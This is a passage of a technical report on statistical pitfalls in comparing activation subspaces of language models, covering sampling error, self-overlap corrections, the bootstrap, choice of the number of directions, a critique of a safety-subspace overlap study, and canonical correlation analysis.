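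Taking differences between matched prompts cancels whatever both prompts in a pair share. For example, a massive activation on the first token disappears if it is the same in both. The method needs pairs that differ only in the property of interest, and if the noise in the two activations is independent, their difference has twice the noise variance. The differences can also share a dominant component. Sharma and colleagues had to remove one linked to the decision to comply or refuse. Kuli found that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions came from using the same speakers in every set of recordings. Across separate groups of speakers, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with the surprise direction, so a high cosine between two emotions could not show that they shared much beyond what any high-energy emotions share.

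### Signals in low-variance directions

Removing the dominant component still leaves the remaining directions ranked by variance, and a low-variance direction can carry a reliable signal. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in sequence, each containing facts about famous people under made-up names. When they averaged the model's activations over the names from each dataset, the six averages lay along one direction in the order of training. Simple classifiers distinguished names in the first dataset from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names they had not seen, although the two groups of activations overlapped substantially when plotted.

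Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the direction by subtracting one group's average from another's rather than by looking for high variance. Classification accuracy along this direction depends on how far apart the group averages are relative to the spread within each group, not on the direction's share of the layer's variance. For two equally common, normally distributed groups, 90% accuracy requires each average to be 1.28 standard deviations from the midpoint. This separation adds 1.64 times the within-group variance to the variance along the direction. If the within-group variance along the direction is 0.01% of the layer's total, the direction holds only about 0.026% of the total even with the separation included. A truncated SVD would probably discard it, and a variance-weighted score would hardly change if only one set of activations had the signal.

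## Sampling error: how far two samples of the same activations overlap

Two batches of cooking prompts will not give exactly the same top direction, even in the same layer of the same model. Each batch's top direction is the true direction, which we would get from unlimited prompts, plus an error that depends on which prompts are in the batch. Two sets of activations can therefore seem to have different top directions only because both estimates have large errors. This is a serious risk in language models, because a layer has thousands of coordinates and a study may have only a few hundred prompts.

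### Why the error grows with d/n

Statisticians study this error with the spiked covariance model. In its simplest form, the activations have a noise variance of 1 in every direction and an extra signal variance of ℓ along one direction, so the true top direction has a variance of 1 + ℓ. The ratio of coordinates to inputs is γ = d/n.

The true covariance between the top direction and any other direction is 0, but in a sample of n prompts it will typically be about √((1 + ℓ)/n). As the earlier formula for near ties implies, this turns the top direction by roughly the covariance divided by the gap between the two variances, which here is ℓ. With 500 prompts and ℓ = 5, that is 0.11/5 = 0.022 radians, or 1.3°. However, a layer of width 4,096 has 4,095 other directions at right angles to one another, and the squares of these small tilts add up. The total error angle θ is given by

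tan² θ ≈ γ(1 + ℓ)/ℓ²,

which is 1.97 in this case, for an angle of nearly 55°.

This approximation is too optimistic when the total tilt is so large. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, give the exact limit as d and n grow in proportion. In the notation used here, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is

(1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ) if ℓ > √γ, and 0 otherwise.

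The paper's ℓ₁ is the total variance, 1 + ℓ. The formula is the approximation for tan² θ with ℓ² replaced by ℓ² − γ, so the angle reaches 90° when ℓ falls to √γ. In the limit, the estimate carries no information about the true direction when ℓ is below √γ.

The table shows the formula's results for a layer of width 4,096. The last column, derived below, is the overlap between the top directions of two independent samples.

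| Prompts | Threshold √γ | ℓ | True top variance | Top variance in the sample | Squared cosine with the true direction | Overlap of two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.86 | 5 | 6 | 15.8 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 2.86 | 20 | 21 | 29.6 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 5 | 6 | 7.0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the true top direction has six times the variance of any other direction, but the estimated direction is still 60° away from it. This error is hard to detect from the sample. Johnstone and Paul show that the largest sample variance is biased upwards, and here it is 15.8 instead of 6. With the same number of prompts, pure noise would produce a largest variance of about 14.9, so a researcher could easily mistake a top direction made of noise for a real one.

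*The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2012) proves that many kinds of random matrix have such a threshold, not only those with normally distributed noise, although its position depends on the singular values of the noise. The paper also gives the accuracy of the left singular vector, which here has one coordinate per prompt. The squared cosine between the estimated and true vectors is 1 − (γ + ℓ)/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)). For 500 prompts and ℓ = 5, this is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the direction in feature space, because the left vector has only 500 coordinates to estimate instead of 4,096. With few prompts, the top component's ranking of those prompts is therefore more reliable than its direction in feature space. With 5,000 prompts, the two are about equally accurate, with squared cosines of 0.81 and 0.83.

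Real activations don't have equal variance in all the remaining directions. The calculation with small tilts still works if we add up the directions one by one:

tan² θ ≈ Σ λ₁λⱼ / (n(λ₁ − λⱼ)²),

where λ₁ is the largest true variance and the sum runs over all the others. Directions with almost no variance contribute almost nothing, so the effective dimension of a layer can be far below its width. A near tie has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with variances of 1.01 and 0.99, the second direction alone contributes 2,500/n, so even 2,500 prompts would be too few to tell which direction comes first. The Davis–Kahan bound depends on the eigengap for the same reason.

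### The overlap of two independent samples

We can write the top direction of one sample as ca + se, where a is the true direction, e is a unit vector at right angles to it, and c and s are the cosine and sine of the error angle, with signs chosen to make c positive. A second sample of the same size gives ca + se′. The dot product of the two estimates is c² + s²(e · e′). Johnstone and Paul report that, for normally distributed data in the spiked model, the error is equally likely to point in any direction at right angles to a. In a wide layer, e and e′ are therefore almost perpendicular, and the dot product is close to c². The overlap of the two samples is the square of this dot product, or about c⁴. The table lists c², so squaring a value from the table gives the overlap.

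*On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (Bun, Bouchaud and Potters, 2016) calls this quantity the self-overlap and derives it for more general covariance matrices. In the general formula, each true direction contributes the product of its squared cosines with the two estimates. In the spiked model, only the top direction contributes appreciably.

The self-overlap falls quickly as the error grows. When ℓ = 5 and each sample has 500 prompts, two samples of the same activations have top directions 75° apart. In a layer of width 1,024, like that of Qwen3.5, the top directions of two samples of 100 prompts would be 78° apart if ℓ were about 5.2. Llorente-Saguer also measured 78° between harmful and harmless prompts in that model. To attribute this angle to the kind of prompt, we would need to know that two batches of harmful prompts give a much smaller one.

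### Correcting the score for a single direction

When the two sets have different true directions, a and b, sampling error lowers their observed overlap by a predictable factor. Let r_A be the squared cosine between a and its estimate, and r_B the same for b. If the errors are random and unrelated, then

observed overlap ≈ r_A × r_B × (aᵀb)².

The self-overlaps are S_A = r_A² and S_B = r_B², so the unknown factor r_A × r_B equals √(S_A × S_B), which we can measure. This gives

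corrected overlap = observed overlap / √(S_A × S_B).

Suppose the true directions for harmful and harmless prompts are 39° apart, which gives a top-direction score of 0.60. With 500 prompts of each kind, a width of 4,096 and ℓ = 20 in both sets, the expected score is 0.29, which corresponds to 57°. Dividing 0.29 by the self-overlap of 0.48 recovers the true score of 0.60.

Evolutionary biologists use the same correction when they compare how body measurements vary in two populations. The software package *EvolQG* (Melo, Garcia and colleagues, 2016) divides the correlation between two covariance matrices by the geometric mean of their "repeatabilities", the correlations expected between repeated samples of one population. The geometric mean of two self-overlaps is also the practical ceiling for the overlap between them. If harmful prompts have a self-overlap of 0.36 and harmless ones 0.81,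 the ceiling is 0.54, so the observed overlap can exceed 0.36 without indicating an error.

The correction can fail badly for subspaces with several directions. Suppose A's true plane is spanned by e₁ and e₂ and B's by e₁ and e₃, so their true overlap is 0.5. If the samples are large enough to find e₁ but too small to find the second direction, each estimated plane consists of e₁ and a random direction. Two estimated planes then overlap by about 0.5, whether they come from two samples of A, two samples of B, or one of each. The corrected overlap is 0.5/0.5 = 1, twice the true value. If the true planes were identical, the three measured overlaps and the corrected overlap would be the same. The data contain no information about the second directions, so applying the correction amounts to assuming that they agree as well as the first ones do.

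The correction also fails for a single direction when two variances are nearly tied. In the earlier example of such a tie, the true top directions of A and B were perpendicular, so their overlap was 0. With a few hundred prompts, the estimated top direction of either set could lie almost anywhere in the shared plane. The self-overlaps and the observed overlap would all be about 0.5, so the corrected score would be 1, which is correct for the planes but not for the top directions.

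Self-overlaps near zero also make the corrected value unstable. If the observed overlap is 0.03 and both self-overlaps are 0.06, the corrected value is 0.5. If another split of the same data gives self-overlaps of 0.03, the corrected value is 1. Sampling fluctuations can also push it above 1. When a direction is this hard to estimate, the only real remedy is to collect more prompts.

### Split halves

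Researchers rarely have a second sample, but they can split the first at random into two halves and compare the directions from each. The halves share no prompts, so their errors are independent, but each half's error is larger because it has half as many prompts. The next table shows the size of this effect in the spiked model for a layer of width 4,096.

| Full sample | Overlap of its two halves | Scaled up to full size | Self-overlap at full size |
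|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, ℓ = 5 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 500 prompts, ℓ = 20 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5,000 prompts, ℓ = 5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The third column uses a formula that psychologists use to predict how reliable a test would be if it were twice as long. If q is the absolute cosine between the top directions of the two halves, the predicted cosine for two full-sized samples is 2q/(1 + q), and the predicted self-overlap is the square of that. The formula works here because doubling the number of prompts roughly halves tan² θ. This isn't true close to the threshold, and in the first row the prediction is only a third of the correct value.

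Dividing a score from the full samples by the overlap of halves gives too large an answer. In the example with a true score of 0.60, this gives 0.29/0.28, or about 1.04. A simple solution is to compare half of A with half of B as well. All the comparisons then involve the same amount of noise, and the correction gives 0.17/0.28, or about 0.60, without any scaling up.

The split has to be random. Bun and colleagues split the daily returns of 300 US stocks into two periods, 2004 to 2008 and 2008 to 2013. For the directions with the most variance, sampling noise could not account for the measured overlaps, presumably because the way the stocks moved together had changed. Similarly, if a file of prompts is sorted by topic and the two samples are its first and second halves, their overlap can reflect the difference in topics as well as sampling error.

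### The bootstrap

The bootstrap repeatedly draws n inputs from the original n with replacement and runs the analysis on each resample. This keeps the sample at full size, but the resamples are not independent. Each contains about 63% of the original inputs, some more than once, and any two have about 40% of the original inputs in common. These shared inputs introduce the same errors into both resamples, which makes the directions look more stable than they are.

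The size of this effect depends on what each resample is compared with. With 5,000 prompts and ℓ = 5, tan² θ for the full sample is about 0.2. A resample has that error plus another of about the same size. For small errors, the overlap is then roughly 0.86 between a resample and the full sample, and 0.74 between two resamples. For two independent samples, it is 0.70. Comparing each resample with the full sample, as the EvolQG package does, therefore inflates the overlap more than comparing resamples with each other.

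Melo and colleagues warn that the bootstrap inflates repeatability in small data sets, but they consider this fairly harmless because dividing by too large a number makes the correction conservative. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to show that two populations are similar, but it biases the result toward finding a difference. For example, if two kinds of prompt share a top direction and their samples overlap at 0.70, a bootstrap ceiling of 0.86 would make sampling noise look like a real difference.

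Shared inputs can also hide a real change. Riabov, Tikhonov and Bouchaud (2025), in *Eigenvector overlaps of sample covariance matrices with intersecting time periods*, calculated the eigenvector overlap expected when two samples share some data, and compared it with overlaps measured in stock returns. When the samples shared little data, the measured overlaps differed strongly from those expected in an unchanging market. The difference shrank as the samples shared more data, although the market's history was the same.

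When d is much larger than n, the bootstrap can err in the opposite direction. In a resample of 500 prompts, at least one prompt will usually appear five times. With a width of 4,096, the noise in that prompt's activation has a squared length of about 4,096, so five copies contribute a variance of 5 × 4,096/500 ≈ 41 along its direction. For ℓ = 5, the top variance in the full sample is only 15.8. The top direction of the resample will then mostly follow whichever prompts appear most often, and two resamples may agree less than two independent samples would.

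El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, found that the bootstrap was similarly erratic in simulations of the largest variance. On pure, normally distributed noise, its estimate of this quantity's sampling variance was four times the true value at d/n = 0.1 and up to 60 times at d/n = 0.5. Its estimate of the bias was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The results were accurate only when the largest variance was far above the others.

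Yao and Lopes (2021), in *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA*, give a more encouraging result. Under certain assumptions, the bootstrap's error for the leading variances is at most of order r/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where r is the effective rank, the total variance divided by the largest. This bound depends on the layer's width only through r. For the spiked example with ℓ = 5, r is about 680 and √500 is about 22, so the result offers no guarantee. If one direction holds 97% of the variance, as PC1 does in Llama-3.1-8B, r is close to 1 and the ratio is small. Both papers concern variances rather than directions, so they are only indirect evidence about overlaps, but in both the bootstrap is safest when a few directions dominate.

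### Tokens from the same text

All these formulas assume independent rows. That may be reasonable with one row per prompt, but many studies use one row per token, and tokens from the same text have related activations. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation in two language models. In a layer of width 4,096, 500 random vectors would account for about 12% by chance, but the activations were also much more structured over time than artificial data. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a feature's signal persists in later tokens and fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

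The effective sample size can therefore be far smaller than the number of rows. Suppose we have 5,000 rows from 50 texts of 100 tokens each, and that, along every direction, any two tokens from the same text have a correlation of 0.5. The error in the top direction comes from products of two projections, and these products have a correlation of 0.5² = 0.25 within a text. The effective number of rows is then

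5,000/(1 + 99 × 0.25) ≈ 194.

Using 194 instead of 5,000 in the spiked model raises the threshold for a layer of width 4,096 from 0.91 to about 4.6. The new threshold is only a rough guide, because correlated rows also change the distribution of the noise. To allow for correlations and extreme values in stock returns, Bun and colleagues made a smaller adjustment of this kind, raising the ratio of stocks to days from 0.5 to 0.55. In effect, they counted 600 days as about 545.

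Splitting the rows at random would put neighbouring tokens in different halves and inflate the self-overlap. Each text should go entirely into one half, and a bootstrap should resample texts instead of tokens. The same applies to prompts written from one template and to recordings of one speaker, as in Kuli's emotion data.

### Reporting an overlap with its floor and ceiling

For harmful and harmless prompts, a researcher can measure the overlap between the sets and the self-overlap of each set in one procedure:

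1. Fix the layer, the preprocessing and the number of directions k, and make the two sets the same size.
2. Divide each set at random into two halves, keeping related prompts together, and compute the activation subspace of each of the four halves.
3. Compare the two harmful halves with each other, and the two harmless halves with each other, to get the self-overlaps.
4. Compare each harmful half with each harmless half and average the four results to get the observed overlap.
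5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many random splits and average the results.
6. Report these averages with the uniform chance level, k/d, and with the overlap between two unrelated kinds of prompt, such as cooking and travel, using samples as large as the halves.

The variation between splits shows whether a result depends on one lucky division of the data, but it does not fully measure uncertainty because every split uses the same prompts.

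Suppose k = 10 in a layer of width 4,096, so the uniform chance level is 0.002, and cooking and travel prompts overlap at 0.15. How to interpret an observed overlap of 0.30 between harmful and harmless prompts depends on each set's self-overlap. If both self-overlaps are about 0.32, two batches of harmful prompts overlap hardly more than harmful and harmless prompts do, so there is little reason to think the two sets differ. If both are about 0.90, the difference is far too large to be sampling error, although the two sets still overlap more than cooking and travel prompts do. If the self-overlaps are 0.03 and the observed overlap is 0.02, the estimates are too noisy to support either conclusion.

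## How many singular directions to keep

The top-direction score is the subspace overlap at k = 1, where the SVD is truncated after one direction. A different k can give a very different score. Researchers usually fix k in advance, keep enough directions to reach a set share of the total variance, cut at the largest eigengap, or cut at the level that pure noise would reach. On the same data, these rules can select anything from a single direction to most of the directions in the layer.

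### Four rules on one spectrum

Suppose a layer has width 1,000 and we have centred activations for 5,000 prompts. The variances along the first eight singular directions are 120, 60, 50, 40, 30, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The other 992 directions are noise, with variances between about 0.3 and 2.1 and a mean of 1. The total variance is about 1,302.

A fixed k, say 10, is easy to reproduce and gives the same chance level in every comparison. Here it keeps the eight real directions and two directions of noise.

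The variance-share rule keeps the smallest number of directions whose variances add up to a chosen share of the total. *Emergence of hierarchical modes from deep learning* (2022) used a share of just over 80% to compare a network's responses to images of different digits, and found that the overlap rose mildly in deep layers. In our spectrum, the five strong directions hold only 23% of the variance, because the noise is weak in each direction but spread across many. The rule would therefore keep about 210 directions for a 50% share and about 730 for a 90% share.

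Real activations can be just as spread out. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a small language model with an internal state of 2,496 coordinates, for which PCA needed 1,131 components to reach 90% of the variance and 2,099 to reach 99%. Switching from the first of these conventional thresholds to the second would raise the chance level from 0.45 to 0.84. A variance threshold works better when the signal makes up nearly all the variance. Shai and colleagues applied thresholds of 95% and 98% to count the dimensions their small transformer used, and its activations settled into a few.

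The eigengap rule cuts the spectrum at the largest drop in variance between consecutive directions. The Davis–Kahan theorem supports this choice because a large gap limits how far a perturbation can rotate the subspace. In our spectrum, the largest drop is from 120 to 60, so the rule keeps one direction and the comparison is again between top directions. If we measure the drop as a ratio, the largest is from 30 to 4.5, and the rule keeps five directions.

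The last rule compares the variances with those of a matrix of pure noise. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the sample variances fill an interval known as the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the bulk as a reference for noise in language-model activations, gives its upper edge as

σ²(1 + √(d/n))².

For our layer this edge is 2.09, so the rule keeps eight directions. For 500 prompts and a width of 4,096, the edge is 14.9, the figure given earlier for the largest variance noise would produce. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, point out that people who look for an "elbow" in a plot of the singular values are roughly cutting at this edge.

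Gavish and Donoho recommend a higher cutoff. Their aim is to recover a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy, and a direction just above the edge is so badly estimated that including it adds more error than it removes. The best cutoff for the singular values is λσ times the square root of the matrix's longer side, where

λ = √(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1))),

and β is the shorter side divided by the longer. Our matrix is 5,000 by 1,000, so β = 0.2 and λ = 1.705. In terms of variance, the cutoff is 1.705² = 2.91, which leaves seven directions. If σ is unknown, the median singular value can stand in for it, and the cutoff for β = 0.2 is about 1.76 times the median.

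The eighth direction has a variance of 2.5, which lies between the two cutoffs. Under the spiked model, its squared cosine with the true direction is about 0.71. Dropping it improves the reconstruction of the matrix, but it is still accurate enough to be useful for comparing subspaces, so the lower cutoff may be better for this purpose.

Both noise cutoffs assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction, but this is rarely true of activations. Suppose a layer contains only noise, with a variance of 1.8 in half its directions and 0.2 in the other half. The average variance is 1, so the edge appears to be at 2.09, but with 5,000 prompts, more than 150 directions would exceed it. It is safer to check which directions reappear in a second sample.

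### How the overlap changes with k

We call this set of activations A and compare it with a hypothetical second set, B, that has the same variances. Both sets have the same five strong directions, but B's first four are A's second, third, fourth and fifth, and B's fifth is A's first. B's three weak directions are orthogonal to A's, and its noise is independent. The table shows the overlap we would report under each rule, using the spiked model to allow for sampling error.

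| Rule | k | Overlap of A and B | Overlap of two samples of A | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigengap | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Largest ratio | 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Gavish–Donoho threshold | 7 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.007 |
| Marchenko–Pastur edge | 8 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.008 |
| Fixed number | 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 50% of variance | 210 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 90% of variance | 730 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

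Every value in the third column is correct for its k, but a researcher would report that A and B have nothing in common if they used the eigengap rule, and that A and B are practically identical if they used the ratio. The Gavish–Donoho threshold and the 90% rule give almost the same score, but the Gavish–Donoho score of 0.71 is about 100 times its chance level, while the 90% rule's score of 0.73 is equal to its chance level.

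As k increases from 1 to 5, the overlap rises from 0 to 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and then 0.99. It then falls, because the sum of the squared cosines stays near 5 while the divisor k grows. It reaches a minimum of about 0.13 near k = 70, then rises again because the overlap expected by chance grows with k. Once k exceeds d/2, the two subspaces must share some dimensions, and at k = 730 this alone keeps the overlap at 0.63 or above. At k = d, both subspaces are the whole layer, so the overlap is 1 whatever the data.

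A plot of the overlap against k, with the chance level and the self-overlap on the same axes, would show all this. In our example, the curve for A and B meets the self-overlap at k = 5, which shows that the strong directions span the same subspace. It then drops below the self-overlap because the weak directions really differ. By k = 210 the two curves have almost merged, so the overlap there can't be used to tell whether A and B differ.

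When there are fewer prompts than coordinates, the plot has to stop before it reaches d, the number of coordinates. A centred matrix of 500 prompts has at most 499 directions with any variance. Some software still returns d right singular vectors, but the extra ones are an arbitrary basis for the directions in which the data don't vary.

The two subspaces can also have different sizes. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced a way of fine-tuning models by adding low-rank matrices to their weights, measured the subspace overlap between the first i singular directions of one such matrix and the first j of another, for many values of i and j. *A Single Linear Layer Yields Task-Adapted Low-Rank Matrices* (2024) gives the formula for this overlap. When *LoRA* compared a matrix of rank 8 with one of rank 64, the top directions overlapped strongly but the others did not.

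A grid like this can reveal when the same direction ranks differently by variance in A and B. In our example, A's top direction has an overlap of 0 with B's first four directions and almost 1 with the first five, so it nearly matches B's fifth direction. This difference in rank is why the top-direction score is 0.

Another possibility is to keep as many directions as are needed to preserve the model's performance. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, replaced the activations in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B with zeros and then restored them one singular direction at a time. To recover 99% of the lost performance, they had to restore 96.9% of the dimensions for the residual stream, but only 39.1% for the output of the attention heads. Keeping 96.9% of the dimensions when comparing residual streams would give a chance level of 0.97 and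 leave almost nothing to measure.

### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Noise made the variance-share rule keep too many directions, but the rule keeps too few when one component dominates the variance, as happens with massive activations. Suppose the first variance in our spectrum rises from 120 to about 1.18 million, which is 99.9% of the new total. A 99% threshold now keeps only that direction. A paper that reported the overlap of "the subspaces that explain 99% of the variance" would then be measuring only how closely the top directions align.

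Raising the threshold doesn't help much. At 99.95% the rule keeps about 250 directions, nearly all of them noise. The seven other real directions together hold only 0.016% of the variance, so only a very narrow range of thresholds would keep them and little else.

The Qwen-2.5-7B activations that Delisle and Tan studied have a spectrum like this, and a 99% threshold would discard almost all the information about the text. A linear regression on the activations without PC1 explained 92% of the variation in token frequency and 68% of the variation in next-token uncertainty. A regression on PC1 alone explained 0% and 4%.

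The rule is also very sensitive to preprocessing. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 95% threshold would keep one direction with the first position included but at least 34 without it, since no direction would then hold more than 2.9% of the variance. For this reason, Wang and colleagues excluded activations of extreme length before estimating dimensions.

Two sets of prompts can also fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If PC1 holds 99.1% of the variance in one set and 98.9% in the other, a 99% threshold keeps one direction from the first and possibly hundreds from the second. The overlap then measures whether a single direction lies inside a large subspace. If the two sets share the dominant direction, the overlap will be close to 1 however much they differ otherwise.

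Removing the dominant direction, or the tokens that cause it, before choosing k avoids these problems. If that isn't desirable, a fixed k is safer than one chosen to reach a set share of the variance.

### Mode Subspace Overlap and harmful prompts

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) used the variance-share rule to test whether harmful and harmless prompts occupy the same directions. Most of the paper is about weights, but this experiment compares activations. Its score, Mode Subspace Overlap, is the subspace overlap with k chosen separately for each matrix, as the smallest number of directions that hold at least a fraction η of the sum of squared singular values.

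The harmless prompts were competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The two sets of harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for safety, and ToxiGen, a collection of statements for studying hate speech. Ponkshe and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from each dataset and recorded the activation at the last generated token in every layer. They did this for safety-trained Llama and Qwen models, and for copies they had fine-tuned on mathematics alone or on mathematics mixed with harmful examples. They then computed the overlap for a range of η values and averaged it over the layers between 65% and 90% of the model's depth.

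Every pair of datasets overlapped more than expected by chance. In some cases, a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful set. In some models the overlap was high even at small η, while in others it grew gradually and became substantial only at larger values. The appendices report similar results with earlier tokens in place of the last one, and with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals in place of the mathematics problems. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they also show every layer separately, and no layer is exceptional.

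Sweeping η is much better than reporting one threshold, and the chance level on the same plot accounts for the rise in k. But neither the main text nor the appendices mentions centring, and the definition applies the SVD directly to the matrix of activations. If the activations were uncentred, the squared singular values measure distance from the origin instead of variance, and the results at small η need a different interpretation.

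A theorem in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* shows why. Take any row of an uncentred matrix, with squared length M, and let R be the sum of the squared lengths of the other rows. The largest singular value then satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α is the average squared cosine between that row and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. One enormous row can make the first direction dominate, but so can many ordinary rows that point in similar directions. Suppose every activation has a cosine of at least 0.9 with one of the others. Then α is at least 0.81, and the first direction holds at least 81% of the sum of squares. For every η up to 0.81, the rule keeps one direction from each dataset. The score is then the squared cosine between two top directions, and both of these lie close to the average activation for their dataset.

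That would explain why some models show high overlap at small η and why the two harmful sets don't stand out there, since activations at one layer tend to have similar averages whatever the prompt. The published curves can't confirm this, because shared directions of variation would also produce high overlap. Repeating the sweep after subtracting one common mean from all three datasets, which keeps the differences between their averages, would distinguish the two explanations.

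At large η, where the mean matters less, there is no self-overlap to compare with. BeaverTails and ToxiGen differ in format and topic, so their overlap doesn't measure how closely two samples from the same dataset would agree. Comparing two halves of each dataset would measure this. For Qwen-2.5-7B, with a width of 3,584, sampling error could be considerable even with 5,000 prompts.

### From high overlap to "no safety subspace"

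Ponkshe and colleagues reason that if harmful prompts activated a distinct subspace, two harmful sets would consistently overlap more with each other than with harmless prompts. They find no such pattern and conclude that there is no evidence of a distinct safety subspace in the activations. They also draw a stronger general conclusion, that safety "is not linearly separable".

The overlap is a poor measure for detecting a small difference. Suppose we keep 50 directions from each set, and the harmful sets share one direction that mathematics lacks. That direction adds at most 1/50, or 0.02, to the overlap between the harmful sets. The difference in format between BeaverTails questions and ToxiGen statements could easily lower that overlap by more. The harmful sets would then overlap less with each other than with mathematics, despite sharing that direction.

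A direction can also separate two kinds of prompt without being among the leading directions of either, as the difference between the harmful and benign averages did in Llorente-Saguer's data.

Uncentred data keep the difference between the two sets' averages, but that difference may barely affect the score. Suppose the average activations have a common part of length 10 and differ by 2 along a perpendicular direction. The cosine between the averages is 99/101, so comparing top directions close to those averages gives a score of about 0.96. If each set is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the perpendicular direction, each average is two standard deviations from the midpoint, and a linear classifier would label 97.7% of the prompts correctly.

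In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues report this kind of separation in language models. They look for the layer where safe and unsafe concepts are furthest apart and use a simple linear classifier there to enforce safety without changing the model's weights. They tested the method in areas including law, finance, cybersecurity and education. If a linear classifier works in all of these areas, safe and unsafe inputs are linearly separable, however much their leading subspaces overlap.

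Ponkshe and colleagues use the term more strictly, to mean a stable subspace that encodes only safety, survives fine-tuning, and can be edited without harming useful abilities. They doubt that such a subspace exists, although they accept in an appendix that researchers can find single directions that strongly affect refusal in a particular model. Ermellino and colleagues' classifier doesn't establish that one exists, because a direction that separates two classes may also carry other information.

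The activation experiment gives a reason to expect trouble from a defence that removes all the leading directions for harmful prompts. If these directions are largely the same as those for mathematics, removing them would probably damage the model's performance on mathematics too. The experiment provides much less evidence about removing a single direction chosen because it separates the two kinds of prompt. A researcher could test that case by projecting out the leading k directions of both sets and training a linear classifier on what remains. High accuracy on new prompts would show that a distinguishing signal lies outside the shared subspace, and repeating the test for several values of k would show how much of the signal remains after each cut.

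## Canonical correlation and its dependence on the number of inputs

Ponkshe and colleagues ran their test separately inside each Llama and Qwen model. Comparisons between models have to be made in data space, usually with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA results depend heavily on the number of inputs, and when there are fewer inputs than coordinates, the correlations can be perfect for any data.

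### Definition and a worked example

CCA starts from two centred matrices with the same n inputs in the same order, X with p columns and Y with q columns. A vector a of p weights combines the columns of X into a single list, Xa, with one number per input. A vector b of q weights does the same for Y. CCA finds the weights that give the most strongly correlated pair of lists:

r₁ = max (Xa)ᵀ(Yb) / (‖Xa‖ ‖Yb‖).

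This maximum is the first canonical correlation. The search then repeats, but each new list must be uncorrelated with the earlier lists from its own matrix. The repeated searches yield r₂, r₃ and so on, until the smaller set has no uncorrelated combinations left.

For centred lists, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between them as vectors in data space. As the weights a vary, Xa covers the whole column space of X. The search is therefore the one that defines principal angles, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two column spaces, as Johnstone notes. The left singular vectors are orthonormal bases of these spaces, so the calculation has three steps:

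1. Centre the columns of both matrices.
2. Compute the SVD of each matrix and keep the left singular vectors with nonzero singular values, U_X and U_Y.
3. Compute the singular values of U_XᵀU_Y, which are the canonical correlations.

Suppose eight prompts cover every combination of long or short, formal or informal, and English or French. Let L, T and G be the lists that code length, tone and language as +1 or −1. These three lists are uncorrelated. Model A has two coordinates, 10L + T and 10L − T. Model B also has two, L and 0.6T + 0.8G.

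Correlations between single coordinates don't show that both models represent tone. Model A's coordinates have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and neither has a correlation above 0.06 in absolute value with B's second coordinate. But subtracting one of A's coordinates from the other leaves 2T, which has a correlation of 0.6 with B's second coordinate. In CCA, the basis for A is L and T, and the basis for B is L and 0.6T + 0.8G, all scaled to length 1. The table of dot products has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.6), so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6.

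### What the invariance buys and what it discards

Multiplying X by any invertible p × p matrix mixes, rotates and stretches its coordinates, but the columns still span the same space, so the canonical correlations stay the same. This invariance allows comparisons between layers of different widths and between separately trained models. It also fits the earlier point that a network can compute the same function in completely different coordinates.

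The drawback is that CCA ignores variance. Tone accounts for about 1% of the variance in model A and length for the other 99%, but the two canonical correlations count equally in an average. Neither correlation would change if the tone signal in A were a thousand times weaker. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington et al., 2024) describes CCA as effectively working on whitened data, meaning data rescaled to have the same variance in every direction. A direction that contains only faint noise then has as much influence as the direction with the most variance.

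### Perfect correlation from too few inputs

The four-prompt matrix from the start of this report has three left singular vectors. Centred lists of four numbers form a three-dimensional space, so the columns of that matrix span all of it. Any other centred matrix for the same four prompts has its columns in the same space, so all the canonical correlations are 1, even if the other matrix contains random numbers.

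The entries of a centred column sum to zero, so the columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, where n is the number of inputs. If both matrices have full rank and at least n − 1 coordinates, both column spaces equal that whole space, and all n − 1 canonical correlations are 1. With 500 prompts and layers of width 4,096, CCA would give 499 correlations of 1 between any two full-rank layers of any two models. Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that any similarity score invariant to invertible linear maps, not just CCA, gives the same value for all full-rank activations once there are at least as many coordinates as inputs.

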